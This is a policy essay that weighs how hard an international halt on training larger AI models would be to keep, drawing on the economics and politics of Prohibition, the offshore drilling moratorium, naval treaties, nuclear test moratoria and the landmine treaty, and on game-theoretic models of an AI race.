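The Eighteenth Amendment to the US Constitution banned the manufacture, transport and sale of intoxicating drinks from January 1920. Brewers had expected moderately strong beer to stay legal, but the Volstead Act, which enforced the amendment, set the limit at 0.5 per cent alcohol. According to Skeptic's *Did Prohibition Really Work?*, a reprint of a 2006 journal article by the historian J. S. Blocker, the country had 1,300 breweries making full-strength beer in 1916 and none ten years later. The number of distilleries fell by 85 per cent, and most of the survivors made little but industrial alcohol. Of 318 wineries, 27 were left by 1925. A few large brewers switched to other products, but most of the rest closed permanently. Coors made porcelain, malted milk and near beer, which was weak enough to be legal, and Miller and Anheuser-Busch did much the same.

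Alcohol is a harder test than whaling of whether a ban can shrink an industry, because alcohol sales were growing before Prohibition. Beer production rose from 1.2 billion gallons in 1900 to 2 billion in 1913, so falling demand can't explain the closures under Prohibition. But the industry's collapse did not make the ban last. Repeal required two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, a stricter rule than the one that protects the whaling moratorium, yet it was ratified in December 1933, less than fourteen years after the ban took effect.

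Brewing also came back quickly, though whisky took longer because it has to age. States could legalise beer of 3.2 per cent alcohol from April 1933, eight months before repeal. Poelmans, Taylor and colleagues (2021) estimated that this created about 81,000 jobs by June, 60,000 of them in April. Breweries that had survived on near beer presumably still had vats and trained staff, and bootleggers had kept many customers drinking.

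### Did the need for tax revenue end Prohibition?

Boudreaux and Pritchard's 1994 article *The Price of Prohibition* attributes both the ban and its repeal to the federal government's need for money. For decades before the First World War, taxes on alcohol supplied about a third of federal revenue, so a national ban would have left a large hole in the budget. The income tax, which dates from 1913, offered a way to fill it. Receipts from taxes on incomes and profits rose from $125 million in 1916 to $360 million in 1917 and $2.3 billion in 1918. In October 1917, Congress passed the law behind the 1918 increase, and two months later it proposed the Eighteenth Amendment.

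The Depression then cut the income-tax revenue that had made the ban affordable. Adjusted for falling prices, income-tax receipts dropped by 60 per cent between 1930 and 1933, and total federal receipts by 37 per cent. *One good outcome of the Great Depression* (Boudreaux, 2023) gives the fall in income-tax revenue as nearly 70 per cent, probably because it does not adjust for prices. The Democratic platform of 1932 called for repeal partly to raise revenue. Alcohol taxes rose from 2 per cent of federal revenue in 1933 to 13 per cent in 1936. Boudreaux and Pritchard cite a leader of the repeal campaign in the House of Representatives, who said in 1934 that repeal would have taken at least ten more years without the revenue argument.

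Restoring the old alcohol taxes would have made up about a third of the federal revenue lost between 1930 and 1933. By the Skeptic article's figures, federal taxes on spirits and beer brought in $482 million in 1919 and less than $13 million in 1929. Total federal receipts fell by about $1.5 billion between 1930 and 1933, and prices in 1919 and 1930 were similar. Some supporters of repeal hoped for far more, including the president of the main repeal organisation, the Association Against the Prohibition Amendment, who predicted at least a billion dollars a year.

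Boudreaux and Pritchard's most persuasive point is that Congress could have pleased drinkers without repealing the amendment. It could have stopped paying for enforcement, much as several states kept adultery laws that nobody enforced. But it could hardly tax a trade that the Constitution prohibited. An ignored ban may therefore last for decades if the government has nothing to gain from repeal.

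Kyvig's *Repealing National Prohibition* (1979) argues that economic distress alone is too narrow an explanation for repeal. It finds widespread discontent by the mid-1920s and stresses the work of the repeal organisations, which objected to federal control over local life well before the government needed the tax revenue, and made economic arguments only late in the campaign. Schrad (2007) describes a wider group of historians who also focused on these organisations when explaining repeal.

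This account doesn't explain why the organisations made no progress in the 1920s, when they were well funded. In 1928 voters elected Herbert Hoover, who supported Prohibition, over an opponent who wanted to end it. The Skeptic article concludes that the Depression was decisive, but it gives as much weight to jobs and relief for poor families as to taxes. We can't separate these motives by timing, because within four years the Depression had cut tax receipts, put millions out of work and brought the Democrats to power. Boudreaux and Pritchard themselves acknowledge that tax was not the only reason.

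Other countries' experience suggests that it doesn't take a depression to end a ban on alcohol. Norway ended its ban on spirits in 1927, and by then most Canadian provinces had replaced prohibition with government-controlled sales. In the United States, discontent with Prohibition probably made repeal possible, and the need for money and jobs brought it forward by some years.

The government may also have had more to gain from repeal than the country did. Vitaliano (2015), in *Repeal Of Prohibition*, estimated that repeal had a net benefit of about 0.33 per cent of national output a year from 1934 to 1937, with a 16 per cent chance that the net benefit was negative. The main cost in that estimate was an increase in alcohol-related road accidents, most of which fell on people outside the Treasury, while the tax revenue went to the federal budget.

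### Offshore drilling

The moratorium on offshore drilling did far less damage to the industry it restrained. From late 1981, Congress used the Interior Department's yearly budget to bar the department from spending money on new oil and gas leases in certain federal waters. President George H. W. Bush added an executive ban in 1990. Companies kept their income, engineers and lobbyists because they could still pump oil under existing leases, including off California, and seek new ones in much of the Gulf of Mexico, on land and abroad.

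The ban was also easy to end. It expired every year unless Congress renewed it, so its opponents needed to stop only one renewal, whereas whaling governments need three-quarters of the votes. They got their chance in 2008, after crude oil prices had nearly doubled in a year (Humphries, *Oil Development on Federal Lands and the Outer Continental Shelf*, 2008). The conservative Heritage Foundation argued in *Congressional Moratorium on Offshore Drilling in the Outer Continental Shelf* that letting the ban lapse would help with gasoline prices. President George W. Bush lifted the executive ban on 14 July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Outer Continental Shelf* (2008), and Congress let its own expire on 30 September.

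Very little drilling followed. A separate law kept nearly all of the eastern Gulf closed until 2022 (Congressional Research Service, 2009). Oil prices collapsed within months of the lapse, which removed much of the pressure to drill. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf and caused a huge spill, which made the safety of offshore drilling a national issue again. By May 2011 the government had held no lease sales in the reopened areas (Hagerty, 2011, *Outer Continental Shelf Moratoria on Oil and Gas Development*).

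High prices returned in 2026 after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, though the Trump administration had started planning new leases before then. BOEM, the federal agency that ran offshore leasing, lists 34 lease sales in the first proposal, six of them off California, in its *11th National Oil and Gas Leasing Program Development*. Campaigners won some changes, and in its petition *Protect Our Coasts*, Oceana thanks the administration for leaving the Atlantic coast and the Pacific Northwest out of the next version. The plans also cover waters off Florida where the government has not allowed drilling since 1995, according to KPBS's *Trump administration ratchets up its fight to get more oil flowing* (2026).

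California is trying to make new leases expensive to use. It can't forbid drilling in federal waters, but it controls the waters between them and the shore. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law that bars companies from using rigs and pipelines in state waters to serve new federal leases. *Can California stop Trump from drilling off its coast?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) attributes the absence of new leases since 1984 largely to public anger over a 1969 spill near Santa Barbara, and cites a July poll in which 63 per cent of the state's voters opposed more drilling. *Offshore oil rigs could be 'toppled' off California under Trump plan* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported that the White House was still trying to reopen the Pacific to new leases in mid-November. By then owners had begun decommissioning eight of the 23 platforms in federal waters off the state, so new leaseholders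 would have less equipment nearby to use.

It is unclear how badly companies want the closed areas. At the last Pacific sale, in October 1984, the government offered 657 tracts and awarded 23, according to the law firm Liskow. MarineLink's *81m Acres Opened in Gulf of America Lease Sale* (2026) reports that twelve companies bid on only 0.4 per cent of the 81 million acres offered in the Gulf in August 2026, even though oil prices had recently been at four-year highs. Winning bids in the Gulf had already fallen from nearly $280 million in December 2025 to $47 million in March 2026, according to Schuler's *U.S. Sets August Date for Third ‘Big Beautiful’ Gulf Offshore Oil Lease* (2026). A sale in Alaska's Cook Inlet that March drew no bids, according to Offshore Engineer's *Alaska's Cook Inlet Set for Fresh Offshore Lease Sale* (2026).

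Companies may have been in no hurry, because the law requires 30 Gulf sales by 2040. Shale fields on land are also quicker and cheaper to develop. The forgone revenue from a closed coast therefore depends on what companies would pay to drill there, which may be very little even if the seabed holds a lot of oil.

### What AI companies earn and what others have invested

An AI halt would resemble the drilling moratorium more than Prohibition, because it would stop new training but leave existing models on sale. But people who argue about a halt tend to quote the industry's total income and investment, so those figures come first.

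OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers of ChatGPT and Claude, are the largest companies whose main business is selling access to such models. Both usually report annualised revenue, which is roughly one recent month's sales multiplied by twelve. For a fast-growing company, this is much more than its sales over the past year. OpenAI's chief financial officer said its annualised revenue reached over $20 billion in 2025 (Sherwood News, *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*, 2026). In August 2026 The Business Times put it above $40 billion (*ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*), and in late September Axios, citing unnamed sources, put it at almost $70 billion (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*). A rise from $40 billion to $70 billion in under seven weeks is hard to believe, so the August figure may have been old or the two figures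 may measure different things. Reuters, citing one source, put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion by the end of July (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, 2026).

| Measure | Amount | Date | How reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, annualised revenue | Over $20 billion | 2025 | Stated by its finance chief, not an annual total |
| OpenAI, annualised revenue | Over $40 billion | August 2026 | Press report |
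| OpenAI, annualised revenue | Nearly $70 billion | September 2026 | Unnamed sources, uncertain |
| Anthropic, annualised revenue | Over $65 billion | July 2026 | One unnamed source |
| Capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | About $725 billion | Planned for 2026 | The companies' own plans, which cover more than AI |

Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon are expected to make $725 billion in capital expenditures in 2026, 77 per cent more than in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). The total includes warehouses, ordinary cloud computing and data centres that run existing models, so only part of it depends on training new ones. But it is several times the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, so investors are paying for demand they expect in later years.

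Some of this money is borrowed. Oracle sold $18 billion of bonds in September 2025, and Meta sold $30 billion a month later. Morgan Stanley analysts estimated that year that data centres would cost about $2.9 trillion worldwide from 2025 to 2028, and that the big technology companies' own cash would cover only about half. A bank or pension fund that has lent against a data centre has a stake in keeping it in use, even if it has no opinion on AI. The loan for Japan's whaling factory ship created the same kind of commitment on a much smaller scale.

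A ban on AI could also cost shareholders money. Michael Cembalest of JPMorgan calculated in September 2025 that AI-related companies had produced about 75 per cent of the returns on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The chipmaker Nvidia reached a market value of $5 trillion in October 2025. A fall of one-fifth from that level would cost its shareholders $1 trillion, and many of them are ordinary people saving for retirement.

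Adding these amounts together would count some of the same money more than once. A share price reflects the profits investors expect, so a fall in Nvidia's share price after a halt would be the same loss as its lower future profits, only earlier. Nvidia's sales are also the data-centre owners' spending, and part of what OpenAI pays for computing is revenue for Microsoft and Oracle.

### How much of that income a halt would remove

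After a halt began, AI companies could keep selling all their existing models, and revenue might keep rising for years as more businesses adopted them. Whaling companies had no comparable income under a full ban, and most brewers found near beer a poor replacement for beer.

A halt would also save the companies money. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, about $5 billion of it on research and training and $2 billion on serving customers. If a halt removed much of the research bill and sales held up, profits could rise at first. No single company can stop training without losing customers to a rival's better model, but a halt that bound all of them would remove that risk.

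This advantage would probably shrink. Developers below the limit could improve their models until they matched the best existing ones, and prices would then fall. Customers who expected better models might cancel plans that depended on them. The biggest loss would be the income from products that require a stronger model, such as a system that could do months of skilled work without help. Nobody knows how much such products would earn, so any estimate of the forgone revenue depends mostly on guesswork.

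The formula for what repeal is worth to an industry can at least show how much depends on that guess. In the low estimate, the August figure for OpenAI and the July figure for Anthropic total about $105 billion, and a halt reduces their sales by about a tenth, or $10 billion a year. In the high estimate, the September figure for OpenAI raises the total to $135 billion, and a halt holds sales at that level when they would otherwise have tripled, so the forgone revenue is $270 billion a year. The profit margins and restart costs are assumptions, and the discount rate is 10 per cent, as in the whaling example.

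| | Whaling | AI, low estimate | AI, high estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgone revenue per year | Not needed | $10 billion | $270 billion |
| Profit margin | Not needed | 20% | 30% |
| Forgone profit per year | $31 million | $2 billion | $81 billion |
| Present value | $310 million | $20 billion | $810 billion |
| Restart cost | $100 million | $5 billion | $50 billion |
| Value of repeal | $210 million | $15 billion | $760 billion |
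| Most the industry would pay for one percentage point | $2.1 million | $150 million | $7.6 billion |

On the low estimate, a slightly better chance of repeal is worth about 70 times as much to the AI companies as it was to whalers, and on the high estimate about 3,600 times as much. At a discount rate of 20 per cent, the two AI figures fall to $50 million and $3.6 billion, still far above the figure for whaling.

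The high estimate is plausible by investors' standards. Reuters, citing Bloomberg News, reported that OpenAI was seeking to raise money at a valuation of $1.4 trillion (*OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports*, September 2026). If investors agreed to that price, they would be betting on profits far above any the company has earned, and presumably on models it has not yet trained. The calculation also leaves out chipmakers and cloud companies, which would lose orders under a ban.

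However, the low estimate could be too high. If the companies saved more on training than they lost in sales, repeal would be worth nothing to them as a group while that lasted. The restart costs are low because companies that still served customers would keep their data centres and many of their engineers, although people who had not trained a large model for ten years would be out of practice.

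### Whether the money makes a halt harder or easier

Given the sums at stake, a halt would probably be hard to keep. AI companies would have a strong reason to fight it and, unlike whalers or brewers, a large legal income to pay for the campaign. Whaling lost much of its value during the moratorium, but ending an AI halt might become more valuable every year, as cheaper chips and better methods reduced the cost of training the forbidden models. The second causal chain, in which a ban shrinks the industry that opposes it, would then have little effect.

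But the income that remains could make a halt easier to accept. Brewers had to oppose Prohibition or find another business, while oil companies could tolerate closed coasts for 27 years because they had plenty of other places to drill. Their low bids suggest that many still have. An AI company with loyal customers, lower research costs and no fear of a rival's next model might decide that a long fight with the government was not worth it, though shareholders who had paid for rapid growth would be harder to satisfy.

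The comparison with oil is limited because a driller who can't lease the Californian coast can look for oil in Texas, while a worldwide halt would leave nowhere to train a larger model. If only one country imposed a halt, companies could move abroad, and its government would worry about rival states.

The tax argument that helped to end Prohibition is weak for AI so far. If the companies paid the American corporate tax rate of 21 per cent on the whole $81 billion in the high estimate, a ban would cost the government about $17 billion a year. That is roughly 0.3 per cent of federal receipts, which were about $5.2 trillion in the 2025 budget year. Before Prohibition, alcohol taxes had supplied about a third of federal receipts. Falling share prices would also reduce taxes on capital gains, but the total loss would still be a much smaller share of receipts than alcohol taxes had been.

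Jobs and investment are a more likely source of pressure. Suppose a halt led the four large companies to cut a third of their planned capital spending, or about $240 billion. That would be about 0.8 per cent of the roughly $30 trillion American economy, although the domestic effect would be smaller because much of the money buys chips made in Asia and some of the data centres are abroad. A cut of that size would not cause another Depression, but it could turn a weak year into a recession. Opponents of the halt would then tell voters that ending it would put people back to work, an argument that worked against Prohibition in 1932.

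AI companies would probably find a halt easiest to accept in its first years, if their existing models kept selling, while investors and builders would feel the loss immediately. Pressure from the companies to end the halt would come later, once they could name a specific product they were not allowed to make. Prohibition in 1933 and the offshore drilling ban in 2008 ended after an outside shock raised the value of what they prohibited. A recession could end an AI halt in the same way, as could convincing evidence that a larger model would find treatments for common diseases. A halt that needed yearly renewal, as the drilling ban did, could lapse during the first such shock, even if the pressure would have passed within months.

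## Bans that touch national security, and the security case on AI

A government can put up with lost tax revenue for years, but it is less willing to tolerate a ban that seems to leave the country exposed to attack. Even so, governments have restricted battleships, nuclear tests and landmines, all of which raised that concern in a way that whaling and refrigerators did not.

### The battleship building holiday

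In February 1922 Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty, which capped their fleets and stopped most battleship building for ten years. Britain kept the right to build two more battleships, which it finished in 1927. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 extended the pause to the end of 1936.

Under the treaty, the British government cancelled four huge battlecruisers that the navy had ordered from British companies in 1921. The industry that could build such ships then shrank to a few firms. The Coventry Ordnance Works, which made heavy naval guns, closed in the mid-1920s. Armstrong Whitworth came close to bankruptcy and merged its arms business with that of its rival Vickers in 1927, which left one private company able to build the largest gun turrets. The number of heavy armour makers fell from five to three. Beardmore's shipyard near Glasgow closed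 in 1930, and Palmers of Jarrow, which also built battleships, closed a few years later.

The holiday was only one cause. The First World War had left Britain with more yards than it needed, and merchant orders collapsed after 1929. Until 1932 the government also told the armed forces to assume that no great war would come within ten years. Palmers depended heavily on merchant ships and might well have failed even without the treaty.

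Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the treaty, and Britain began two new battleships on 1 January 1937, the first day it could. One of them, the *King George V*, took almost four years to build. The *Queen Elizabeth*, begun in 1912, had taken a little over two, but it was smaller and less complicated. Japan's *Yamato* also took about four years, and the American *North Carolina* about three and a half. All three countries had stopped building battleships, so these times can't show how quickly an industry in full practice would have worked.

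Armour and gun turrets limited British warship building more than hulls did. In 1938 the navy ordered armour from Czechoslovakia because British mills could not make enough. The battleship *Vanguard*, begun in 1941, used turrets made during the First World War because new ones would have taken too long to build.

Historians disagree about how much this mattered. Correlli Barnett's *The Collapse of British Power* (1972) presents the treaty as a disaster that left Britain unable to defend its empire. David Edgerton's *Warfare State* (2005) argues that Britain still had one of the strongest arms industries in the world in the 1930s. Christopher Miller's *Planning and Profits* (2018) stresses how industrialists and naval planners worked together to preserve capacity. They disagree partly because they use different standards, since Britain could build as many warships as any rival and still have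 too few to fight Germany, Italy and Japan at once. The navy had also spread its orders for cruisers and destroyers among the surviving yards, partly to keep their workers together, so the losses were worst in the heavy equipment that only battleships needed.

Some Japanese admirals defended the treaty because they thought Japan would lose an unrestricted building race with the United States. Their opponents resented a limit of three Japanese battleships for every five American ones. In 1933 and 1934 the navy minister forced several leading supporters of the treaty to retire. The treaty had left the officers who hated it in uniform, with a budget and growing public support, whereas a whaling company that scraps its ships may stop lobbying.

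### American nuclear testing

The United States last tested a nuclear weapon in September 1992. Congress then imposed a nine-month moratorium on testing, which President Bill Clinton extended. He signed the test-ban treaty in 1996, but the Senate rejected it in 1999, so the American moratorium rests on policy rather than a treaty in force.

The weapons laboratories, the restrained industry in this case, had used nuclear tests to develop new designs and check old ones. The government paid them to accept the restraint. Its stockpile stewardship programme promised more than $40 billion over ten years for other ways of judging whether ageing weapons would work. The laboratories got some of the world's fastest computers, a giant laser at Livermore in California, and experiments that compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. Weapons scientists got interesting work, and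 the laboratories gained a budget that depended on the claim that tests were unnecessary.

This made the laboratories partial defenders of the moratorium. Their directors have reported every year since the mid-1990s on whether the stockpile needs a test, and they have not said it does. But in 1999 they gave senators only cautious support for the treaty, because they could not guarantee that stewardship would always work. A laboratory that promised too much would be blamed if a weapon failed, and its staff could expect work if testing resumed.

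Funding preserved the science better than the practical skill of testing. Government plans from the late 2010s allowed six to ten months to prepare a simple explosion in Nevada and two to three years to prepare a fully instrumented one. Someone who was 30 at the last test turned 64 in 2026, so most of the people who drilled the shafts and wired the instruments must have retired, and their hands-on knowledge is harder to replace than computer code.

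On 30 October 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that testing warheads is the Energy Department's job, not the Department of War's. Some people thought Trump meant missiles, and later statements by the vice-president and the defence secretary did not make clear what he meant. The energy secretary said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

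In February 2026 Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary at the State Department, said the United States would return to nuclear testing, but not to huge explosions in the atmosphere. He said data from a station in Kazakhstan pointed to a small Chinese test in June 2020. According to *ZDA načrtujejo obnovitev jedrskih poskusov* (2026), a Slovenian report based on AFP, an American research centre found no convincing evidence of an explosion, and the head of the test-ban organisation said its network had recorded nothing consistent with one. That network can miss very small blasts, so neither finding rules out Yeaw's claim. China denies the claim.

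The following month another official, Thomas DiNanno, told senators that the government had not decided what form any tests would take. Mediafax's *SUA evaluează reluarea testelor nucleare* quotes him as saying that not testing put the United States at an "intolerable disadvantage". Yeaw later told a military conference in Omaha that suspected Chinese tests justified American preparations, according to Defense Daily's *Yeaw Ties Nuclear Testing Concerns To Arms Control, Modernization*.

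Eleven months after the order, NNSA (2026), the agency in charge of the weapons laboratories, announced a chemical explosion in Nevada intended to make small nuclear tests easier to detect. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) links the explosion to China's alleged method of muffling a blast in an underground space. At least by then, the suspicion that a rival was cheating had led to better monitoring rather than an American nuclear test.

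The best argument for the moratorium on nuclear testing is about security. *Experts* (Losey, 2025) reports that specialists agree other countries would follow an American test with their own and use the chance to catch up. The United States has carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests and China about 45. If everyone stops testing, the United States, which has the most data, keeps its lead. A president can support the moratorium for this reason without sympathizing with disarmament campaigners.

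### Landmines

The landmine treaty had unusually strong campaigners behind it. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize, and that December governments signed the treaty in Ottawa. It prohibits the use, production and stockpiling of anti-personnel mines. More than 160 countries eventually joined, but Russia, China and the United States did not.

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, five of its neighbours decided that they might need the mines again.

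| Country | Joined | Parliamentary vote to leave, 2025 | Withdrawal took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latvia | 2005 | 66 to 14 | December 2025 |
| Lithuania | 2003 | 107 to 0 | December 2025 |
| Estonia | 2004 | 81 to 1 | December 2025 |
| Finland | 2012 | 157 to 18 | January 2026 |
| Poland | 2012 | 413 to 15 | February 2026 |

Campaign groups and the Red Cross argued that mines kill mostly civilians, often years after a war, and that withdrawals would weaken the treaty elsewhere. In each of the five parliaments, fewer than a fifth of those voting for or against withdrawal sided with them. The groups had kept their staff, their access to diplomats and most of the treaty's members for a quarter of a century, but they had no answer to defence ministers who wanted mines to slow an invading army and whose voters lived near the border.

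A threat on the border does not always make a country withdraw. Norway borders Russia and stayed in the mine ban treaty, and its foreign minister criticised Finland's decision to leave. But Norway's border with Russia is only about 200 kilometres long, compared with more than 1,300 for Finland's. Finland had also joined late, over the objections of people who thought its defence relied on mines.

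Restarting production looks fairly easy. Finland and Lithuania announced plans to make mines, and in December 2025 Poland's deputy defence minister said his country would resume production once it left the treaty. The Polish state company Belma had kept making anti-tank mines, which the treaty allows. An anti-personnel mine is a simple device, so a company that already handles explosives and fuses has little to relearn.

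### When a security threat defeats a ban's defenders

Japan's treaty admirals and the landmine campaigners lost once their governments saw a particular rival as a threat. Supporters of the nuclear test moratorium have done better, perhaps because they can argue that new tests would help China more than the United States. They have not won yet, since the order to resume testing still stands.

| Ban | Did the main rival accept it? | What kept skills alive | What leaving required |
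|---|---|---|---|
| Battleship building | Yes, until Japan left | Orders for smaller warships | Two years' notice |
| American nuclear tests | In public, though Washington alleges secret tests | Stockpile stewardship | A presidential decision |
| Landmines | No, Russia never joined | Legal anti-tank mines | Six months' notice |

A supermajority rule gives little protection in such cases, because a country can still leave, as Japan left the IWC. Once Poland had given notice, the votes of the other 160 members had no effect on its withdrawal.

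The states that restrained themselves also paid, directly or through other orders, to keep some of the skills they might want again. This lowers the cost of restarting and makes the ban easier to end. It may also have made the ban easier to accept, because a defence ministry will give up more if it believes it can recover quickly.

### What the United States and China have said and done about AI

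American policy in 2025 was openly competitive. Trump cancelled Joe Biden's order on AI safety in his first week in office, and in July his administration published a national AI plan called *Winning the Race*. The same month, China proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. In December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to Chinese customers, which eased one of the main restrictions.

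The United States and China resumed talks in 2026. After Trump visited Beijing in May, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that both presidents wanted official talks on AI. The summit also created a trade board for "non-sensitive goods", which seems to exclude AI and advanced chips, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*. In July, former American officials argued in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) that the talks would help American security because Washington would learn about China's advances and weaknesses.

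U.S. and Chinese officials met in September. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) calls this the countries' first AI dialogue, although Biden's officials had held a round in Geneva in 2024. A few days later the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which match closely except that the American one uses Trump's preferred name for AI, "super intelligence". They promise an exchange of views on risks and benefits, which falls far short of a limit on training.

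The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, gave more specific aims on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the countries to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen nine days later, Bessent said that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, and that no major operation should begin without a person taking part.

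VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting contains this agreement. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports that China's own account mentions keeping AI under human control but no limits on military systems. It adds that Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 to keep decisions about nuclear weapons in human hands. The newer understanding covers more operations, but TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained which operations count as major or how anyone would check compliance.

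Meanwhile, both countries were competing harder. In July China launched the organisation it had proposed, which had 37 members by November. The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’* describes how ten countries in an American-led group signed a declaration on AI supply chains on 15 November. A day later the Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese customers from renting advanced chips in foreign data centres. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes Bessent's view that China is probably "many years behind" in chips.

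Trump has been less consistent. After Shenzhen he said he was open to reasonable rules, but not to any that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". According to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), he also told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". Someone who believes that will accept an incident hotline, which requires giving up almost nothing, but has no obvious reason to accept a halt.

### Whether a halt would exempt the military

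Governments often leave their armed forces out of rules on AI. The European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military or defence purposes. The United States is expanding its military use of AI. In September 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to develop the use of AI and drones, Frudd reports. A halt that closed military programmes would therefore face opposition from inside the government as well as from companies.

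A military exemption would make a halt easier to pass but could defeat its purpose. The stewardship programme works because it simulates nuclear explosions instead of setting them off, but training a military model uses the same kinds of chips and methods as training a commercial one. If armies could exceed the limit, the forbidden work would continue in secret, and each country would have to assume that its rival was doing it. Defence contracts would also keep companies' best researchers practised in this work, much as research permits kept Japan's whalers at sea.

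Armies would not have to disarm under a halt, since they could still adapt current models to new tasks and put them into drones and planning software. The Shenzhen understanding concerns the use of AI, so it would not prevent the training of larger models. A general could, for example, keep a human in every decision and still order a more capable system.

Whether a government would stop training AI for military use probably depends on whether it could catch a rival that continued. Navies could count each other's battleships, which spent years in plain view, and a worldwide network monitors for nuclear tests, but an army can hide mines in a warehouse. Large training runs fall somewhere in between. They need many advanced chips, and Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues that the specialised supply chain for those chips gives governments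 leverage. But data centres would still be serving customers during a halt, so inspectors would have to find out whether the chips were also being used for training.

### Does rivalry make restraint impossible?

Opponents of a halt often argue that China would carry on if America stopped. This makes AI look like a prisoner's dilemma, in which two players would both be better off cooperating, but each does better by defecting whatever the other does. Without a way to enforce an agreement, both defect.

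Carlsmith thinks this may make the situation seem harder than it is. In his example, a country that builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, runs a 50 per cent risk of human extinction. If its rival builds it instead, the risk is 60 per cent. A country that expects its rival to rush should therefore rush too. But if neither rushes, the risk falls to 10 per cent, and a country that rushes while the other waits raises its own risk of destruction by 40 percentage points. It may therefore prefer to wait as long as its rival does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. It has two stable outcomes, both countries waiting or both rushing, and which one happens depends on what each expects the other to do.

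The better choice in the example depends on how bad defeat is compared with extinction. A world led by your own country has a value of 1, a world led by the rival 0, and the outcome after both wait 0.5. If extinction is no worse than the rival's victory, rushing alone is slightly better, at 0.5 against 0.45 for waiting together. If extinction is worse than the rival's victory by more than an eighth of the difference between the two victories, waiting is better. Rushing therefore makes sense only for someone who considers the rival's victory almost as bad as extinction.

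Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) built a fuller model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, in which two states each choose to race or to pause. A safe win is worth 1, and a state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its system, which harms both states by an amount C. A pause removes that danger but slows the state down. The model also includes the size of one side's lead, how much the winner gains over the loser, and how predictable the race is.

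Take two equally capable states in a fairly predictable race where the winner takes everything. If both pause, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning safely, so pausing is worth 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, the racer's chance rises to about 82 per cent, and racing is worth:

0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × C)

This equals 0.5 when C is about 1.6. If losing control would be more than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good, a state should pause as long as its rival does. If the rival races, pausing leaves only an 18 per cent chance of winning, and C must exceed 8.9 before pausing is still the better choice. Their formulas give these thresholds for equally capable states:

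| Assumptions | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything, race fairly predictable | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| Winner takes everything, race less predictable | C above 0.8 | C above 2.2 |
| Loser still gets 30 per cent of the prize, race fairly predictable | C above 0.8 | C above 5.9 |

Below the lower threshold in each row, the states race. Between the two thresholds they are in a stag hunt, where each will pause only if it trusts the other to pause too. Above the higher threshold, both pause without any agreement.

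The result changes if one state has a lead. Suppose the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both states followed the same policy, with the other assumptions of the first row unchanged. The leader will pause at any C if its rival does, because it expects to win anyway. The state that is behind will not join until C reaches about 3.6, since cutting corners is its best hope of catching up. When C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the other state races. American chip controls, which aim to widen the lead, could therefore make it easier for the United States to pause but harder to get China to do the same. The test moratorium is consistent with the leader's behaviour in this model, as the United States has the most to lose from a new round of tests.

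The model makes restraint look easier than it would be, because it assumes that a pause removes all risk. If a pause left a 5 per cent risk and the chances of winning stayed the same, the 1.6 in the table would rise to about 2.7. The modelled pause also ends when one state builds the system safely, so the model does not describe a halt that lasts for decades. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that they treat the race as a single decision by two players, and they expect that adding countries would make pausing less attractive. Their paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of them work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The algebra still shows that rivalry alone does not settle the question.

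The harder problem is what leaders believe, because a government acts on its own estimate of C. Roussel and colleagues argue that perceived risk is rising, and cite surveys, open letters and Biden's 2023 order on AI safety. The order is poor evidence of a lasting trend, since Trump cancelled it. VOA reports that he has called the technology "almost completely good", which implies a low C, and his remark about winning implies that the winner takes everything. The model predicts a race when leaders hold those beliefs. Carlsmith similarly argues that players who do not believe in the danger would race whatever their rival did, and would not even want an agreement in which everyone slowed down.

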